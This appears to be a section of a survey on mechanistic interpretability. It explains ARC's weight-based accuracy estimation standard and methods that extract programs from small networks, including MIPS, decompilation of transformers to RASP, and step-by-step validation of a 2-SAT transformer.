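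This explains much more of how the network finds a position than the running maxima alone do. However, the network makes no mistakes on the simplified inputs, so its 4.7% error rate must come from the eight numbers that Keane removed. Someone replied asking Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy, deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane posted code but wasn't sure it met the request, and the discussion ends without an estimate.

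### Explaining an accuracy of 95.3%

That request reflects an unusually strict standard. For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its performance by deduction from its weights. The estimate has to compete with sampling, or running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the underlying conjecture that some method of deduction can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

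One run of the 432-parameter network takes 2,880 multiplications. With 1,000 runs, or about 2.9 million multiplications, sampling typically estimates the network's accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC's open challenge is to match this by deduction. To rule out a lucky guess, the method also has to work on average for copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

ARC has met the standard for the smallest network, which fails about once in 13,000 sequences. The network's score difference has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with coefficients that depend on which region the two inputs fall in. ARC checked the regions one by one and calculated the error rate from the coefficients. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. For a network with 32 parameters and three inputs, ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number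 of checks. A network with ten inputs has far too many regions for this approach.

ARC calls its even stricter test for a full understanding surprise accounting. The test adds up, in bits, how surprising the result of each check in the explanation is, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The total should not exceed the bits of optimisation that went into the network. For the smallest network, the total was about 40 bits, including 22 from two pairs of coefficients that agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

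In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC explains why correlations observed on samples don't count as explanations. ARC's rule is never to assume that the unseen behaviour of a network, or of its parts, resembles the behaviour already seen. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the explanation can't assume that they are correlated in general. By this rule, matching traces, training probes and measuring IIA can all suggest an explanation but can't be one. The MD5 network illustrates the danger, since its fault appears only on longer texts.

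ARC has since found a more efficient way than sampling to estimate the expected output of a different kind of network, wide feedforward networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes the method, which tracks an approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs for the same precision. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the results.

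This doesn't solve the problem of the second-largest number. The method assumes that activations are nearly normally distributed, which is reasonable for wide random networks but not for trained ones. Matching sampling on random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width is also still an open problem, and a network with 16 neurons and ten steps is nearly as deep as it is wide. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using learned structure to improve an estimate.

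ARC's executive director is also cautious. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the research as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, to which the director gives less than even odds.

### Looser standards

Other researchers have moved away from complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, using practical tests to measure progress. Grant and colleagues also want to use their count and phase variables for a practical purpose, to predict and control a network's behaviour, and they don't expect a trained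 network to match a simple program exactly.

Swapping the count produces the right number of responses 99% of the time in the LSTMs, even though nobody has explained every weight or derived the networks' accuracy. This looser standard is enough for many purposes, but not when the main concern is a rare input that no test includes, which is why ARC wants to work from the weights.

ARC's standard also measures how well an algorithm can estimate the network's accuracy, which is a separate question from whether neurons hold a variable. Neurons 2 and 4 hold the running maximum to a good approximation whether or not anyone can calculate that accuracy. An algorithm might also estimate the accuracy very well in terms that no person could read. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

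## Recovering variables and programs without a given algorithm

Logging an algorithm's variables requires having the algorithm first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) points out that nobody can propose an algorithm for a network that predicts how proteins fold. ARC had to work out its network's running maximum by hand from the weights. Other researchers have tried to recover variables, and even whole programs, more systematically.

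### From a recurrent network to Python code

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on examples of a task and then turns the network into a Python program.

It begins by looking for the smallest network that works. Each network has the form

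$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small feedforward networks. Five numbers set the size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of $f$ and $g$. MIPS tries larger and larger sizes until one of five random starts gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples, then searches back down for the smallest size that still works. The size alone can be informative. To repeat the number from $k$ steps ago, the smallest network has $k+1$ hidden neurons, one for each number that it has to remember.

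The next step removes arbitrary changes of basis. Suppose that $f$ is simply $Wh + Vx + b$, and that $g$ reads the state through the weights $U$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the hidden state $Ah$ works equally well with the weights

$$W' = AWA^{-1}, \qquad V' = AV, \qquad b' = Ab, \qquad U' = UA^{-1}.$$

Training produces one of these versions more or less at random. MIPS chooses an $A$ that makes $W$ as close to diagonal as possible, to minimize interaction between the coordinates of the state. It then simplifies the input weights and biases in a similar way and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

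For the task of summing the last five inputs, MIPS without the simplification produces a correct program whose five variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, with updates such as $a' = -b + c + 190$. Working through the updates shows that no variable holds a single input. The last one, for example, holds the sum of the inputs from one and four steps ago. After the simplification, the program passes the last five inputs along a row of five variables and adds them up. A search for a neuron that holds the input from three steps ago would fail on the first version and succeed on the second, although both compute the same thing.

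### Bit clusters and integer lattices

MIPS then replaces the continuous hidden states with discrete ones. In the network for binary addition, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as the four values of two bits, the sum bit and the carry. Representing $b$ bits takes $2^b$ clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this search works only for very small states.

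The four clusters could equally stand for the column's total, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each total corresponds to exactly one combination of sum bit and carry, so the clusters alone can't show which description is right. MIPS has to select one based on which gives simpler code.

Whole numbers form a lattice, a regular grid that the network may have stretched, tilted and shifted. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5, so MIPS uses that as the spacing:

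| Activation | Calculation | Integer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 | 2 |
| 6.2 | 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 | 4 |
| 7.7 | 1.5 × 5 + 0.2 | 5 |

The integer 3 would be at 4.7, but none of the recorded states falls there. The starting point is arbitrary, since 0, 1, 3 and 4 fit equally well with a shift of 1.7. In several dimensions, MIPS compares the volumes of grid cells instead of the gaps between points. If noise changed the last value to 7.71, the exact common divisor would drop to 0.01, so any practical version needs some tolerance.

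Once every state has a label, $f$ and $g$ are look-up tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it can always build a formula by listing the rows that give 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on their sum. For integers, it tries a linear formula first, then combinations of addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainders and a few other operations.

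For binary addition, with $c$ and $d$ as the next two input bits, it found

$$a' = b \text{ XOR } c \text{ XOR } d, \qquad b' = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1 \text{, otherwise } 0.$$

This is the ripple-carry adder, with $b$ as the carry, and MIPS recovered it without being given the carry in advance. Michaud and colleagues then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still fail on inputs longer than the ones they tested, as the MD5 network did.

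### Where MIPS fails

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and recovered a correct program for 32. They had already discarded tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases the network worked but MIPS couldn't turn it into code. They also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, which wrote correct programs for 30 of the 62 from a pair of example lists. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The comparison dates from January 2024 and is now only of historical interest.

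MIPS often failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and a running sum modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed on the running maximum. If a network places remainders on a circle, as many do, the remainders modulo 5 form a regular pentagon, which is neither a set of bits nor part of any lattice.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Noise can put a few wrong integers in the look-up table. A person could still guess the rule, but the formula search needs a perfect table. In other cases, such as the task of finding the most frequent number, the network computes with continuous quantities, so there are no discrete states to find.

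*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem with a transformer designed to be easy to read. Each coordinate of its residual stream holds one variable, and new results go into new coordinates instead of being added to old ones. By the end of training, each attention head copies a value from a single position, and each small feedforward unit reads just two variables. The researchers can then identify each head's copying rule and fit a formula to each unit.

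This design matched MIPS on most of their shared tasks, though it reached only 99% on binary addition. It also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. It failed on division by 3 and on a particle in a magnetic field, which MIPS couldn't solve either.

A correct formula can still hide the network's own variable. For the XOR of the last two bits, $x$ and $y$, the extracted code first computes

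$$v = 3.57(x-0.41)(y-0.41) - 0.61$$

and then combines $v$ with the inputs. The whole program simplifies to $x + y - 2xy$, which is exactly XOR, but $v$ has disappeared. It is about 0 when both bits are 0, −1.5 when they differ and 0.6 when both are 1. Anyone who wants to know what the network stores needs the code before the simplification.

The network's design also affects which algorithm it learns. The network normally computes $y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$ to pick the larger of two numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feedforward units, it learned to copy the larger number using attention instead.

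### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work with ordinary transformers of the GPT-2 type. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr compiles programs of this kind into weights, and Huang and colleagues go in the opposite direction. Their dialect has four main operations:

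- "Select" gives every pair of positions a score.
- "Aggregate" averages a variable over the positions so far, with weights that depend on those scores.
- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, like a feedforward layer.
- "Project" turns a variable into scores for the next token.

A program starts with only two variables, the token at each position and the position itself.

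The main obstacle to an exact translation is layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector by the spread of its own values. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed linear operation can replace it with almost no effect on the outputs. The residual stream then becomes a sum of contributions, each of which follows a particular route from the tokens or positions through some of the heads and feedforward layers. The translation gives each route its own variable and multiplies the weights along it into a single matrix. In a first-layer head, for example, the part of the score that depends on the two tokens is

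$$\text{token}_i^\top \big(E^\top Q^\top K E\big)\, \text{token}_j,$$

where $E$ turns tokens into activation vectors, and $Q$ and $K$ are the head's weights. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, however wide the network is. A person can read from it how strongly one token attends to another without having to find the right neurons or directions.

Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives the same outputs as the transformer if the linear replacement is exact. But the program grows quickly with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, a one-layer transformer becomes 56 lines and a four-layer one becomes 16,201,616.

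They therefore prune it with trainable switches, which remove as many parts as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. They prune groups of lines first, so they never have to write out the full program. The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with named operations from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". It keeps a replacement only if the program still behaves like the network. If no operation in the library fits a matrix or function, a person has to interpret it.

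The decompilation counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the transformer at every position that the training scored. On the task of finding the most frequent token, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrink to three lines that average the tokens so far and choose the one with the largest share.

### Two extracted programs

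One of the tasks is to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. After reading 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, the transformer has to write the same four numbers. Apart from the start and end of the list, the extracted program does the following at each position:

1. It stores the previous token in a variable $p$.
2. It finds the earlier position where $p$ equals the current token.
3. It outputs the token at that position.

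For example, when the current token is 23, the match is the position of the 6, because the token before it was 23. Researchers had already proposed this algorithm for copying, but the decompiler found it without being given $p$ as a variable to look for.

Another network reads strings of brackets nested at most four deep and has to say which symbols may come next. A programmer would keep a count of the open brackets. The extracted program instead uses the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the text so far. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share shows how much one bracket is worth:

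| Text after the start marker | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Depth | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| `(()` | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| `(())` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | `(` or the end |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | `)` |

The depth is the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets, divided by the share of the start marker. The program only compares these shares and doesn't need to compute the depth. The counting transformers that Grant and colleagues studied use averages in a similar way.

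### Which transformers can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In the main experiments, decompilation worked almost only for networks that also handled the longer inputs:

| Tasks | Networks generalise to longer inputs | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 tasks decompiled | 0 of 3 |
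| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 |

All five failures among networks that generalise come from layer normalisation, which those networks seem to need. Binary addition is one of the three algorithmic tasks for which no network generalises. The best network for addition got only half of the short sums right, so it probably contained no adder to extract.

Huang and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that transformers generalise when they have learned a short program. But the success criterion may create part of the pattern. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a network that fails on long inputs may give erratic answers there that no short program could reproduce. To check this, they took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required a match only on short inputs. Three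 of the six could then be decompiled.

Repeated training also produced some exceptions to the link between generalising and being decompilable. On a task with three interleaved sequences, two out of ten networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. On a harder copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. The link is still strong, but decompilation isn't a reliable test of whether a network will generalise.

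In the repeated runs, pruning ten networks for the most-frequent-token task left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program. The program describes the algorithm but not which head or layer carries it out, so a researcher has to go back to the pruned network to find that location.

### A network that checks every assignment

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) did more of the interpretation by hand but tested it more strictly. They trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. A clause such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false" requires at least one of its two conditions to hold. The network decides whether any assignment of the variables satisfies all ten clauses, and is right 99.76% of the time.

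The network appears to check every possible assignment, which is feasible because five variables have only 32. The usual fast method for 2-SAT instead follows chains of implications. For example, if the clause above holds and $x_1$ is false, then $x_2$ must be false too. In the network's first layer, attention gathers the two conditions of each clause at one position. The second layer reads those positions, and 34 of its 512 hidden neurons then determine the answer. Each of the 34 responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and strong activation in any one of them makes the network answer "satisfiable".

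The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on a fixed list. The other uses decision trees, which can also capture cases where an assignment makes the neuron less active.

### Testing every step

To test such an account, Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the proposed program into the same number of steps. Let $T_i(x)$ be the network's activations after step $i$, $H_i(x)$ the program's state at that point, and $h_i$ the program's $i$-th step. A function $\alpha_i$ converts activations into a program state, like a probe, and $\gamma_i$ converts a state back into activations. Four axioms then have to hold on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

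1. The network's state matches the program's after every step: $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x)$.
2. Each program step is right on its own, starting from the network's previous state: $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))$.
3. The network gives the same output if it continues from the program's state, $\gamma_i(H_i(x))$.
4. It also gives the same output if the program replaces only step $i$.

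Checking the steps separately isn't enough, because small errors can add up. If ten steps each went wrong independently on 5% of inputs, the whole program would go wrong on about 40%.

For the first layer, the clauses in the program matched those in the activations on every test formula, as long as the order within a clause didn't count. Replacing the layer's activations with standard ones for each clause changed the answer for at most 4.2% of formulas. The results for the 34 neurons are more revealing. The table gives upper limits on the error rates:

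| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The program predicts the wrong pattern of active neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The network's answer changes when it continues from the program's pattern | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists predict the neurons less accurately but reproduce the output better. A researcher who tested only outputs would choose the less accurate description of the neurons. The output test is also easy to pass here. The network makes mistakes on 0.24% of formulas, so any correct method for 2-SAT would agree with it about as well as the simple lists do.

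Part of the replacement test's apparent success may depend on unusually strong activations. Palumbo and colleagues set each active neuron to 2, well above their 0.5 threshold for counting it as active. Without this amplification, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of answers for the simple lists and 24.9% for the trees.

The axioms also depend on when two states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues applied them to the modulus-113 network that Nanda and colleagues had explained with waves. The explanation passed when they treated states as equal to those with the same effect on everything later. When they rounded the waves to one decimal place instead, the second step failed on every input.

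These axioms always compare the program and the network on the same input, so they leave out something that interchange interventions test. Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange intervention accuracy checks only the output. The two kinds of evidence therefore complement each other.

### Assumptions and scale

None of these methods starts with a list of variables, but each one limits the kinds of explanation that it can find.

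| | MIPS | Decompiling to RASP | The 2-SAT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Hidden states stand for bits or whole numbers | Layer normalisation is almost linear, and few routes matter | The network works in steps that a person can recognise |
| What counts as success | A program that solves the task perfectly | The same predictions as the network on 90% of inputs | Few errors in each step, in the steps combined and in the output |
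| What limits its size | The number of ways to label the states | The number of routes, which grows exponentially with depth | Human effort, and $2^n$ assignments for $n$ variables |

MIPS has the strictest standard for the program but can fail because of a few wrong entries in a table. Decompilation tolerates more disagreement and works on ordinary transformers. The 2-SAT study gives the clearest account of individual neurons but is the hardest to extend. Twenty variables have over a million assignments, so a network of the same size would need a different algorithm, and the researchers would have to start their analysis again.

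Nobody has decompiled a large language model. Huang and colleagues think a whole model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) took a step in this direction by using a language model to write Python programs that predict attention heads' patterns. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. Replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with the programs' predictions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%.

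That takes few resources, but the programs explain less than one might conclude from the number. Many heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. In one of the models, TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The best program for a head was usually one the language model had written for a different head. Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only where a head attends, not what information it moves.

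Saulus and colleagues want to find the variables without choosing a programming language first. They assume that neurons affect each other through a small number of hidden factors. With 100 neurons and three factors, a table of all possible direct links has 10,000 entries, while the links to and from the factors need only 600. They prove that the factors can be recovered, up to relabelling, if each factor has some neurons that affect only it and others that are affected only by it. The method produces groups and the connections between them, but a person still has to work out what each group means. They have tested it on simulated data with known factors, and on one network that does arithmetic, where they could judge the result only by inspection.

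AI systems can now do some of this work themselves. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, GPT-6-Astra had to build, change or analyse small networks by writing its own programs to study their weights. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determine the answer, including 40 questions about a property of a network, such as its highest possible output. It answered only 65 of 126 such questions correctly when the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that GPT-6-Astra couldn't see.
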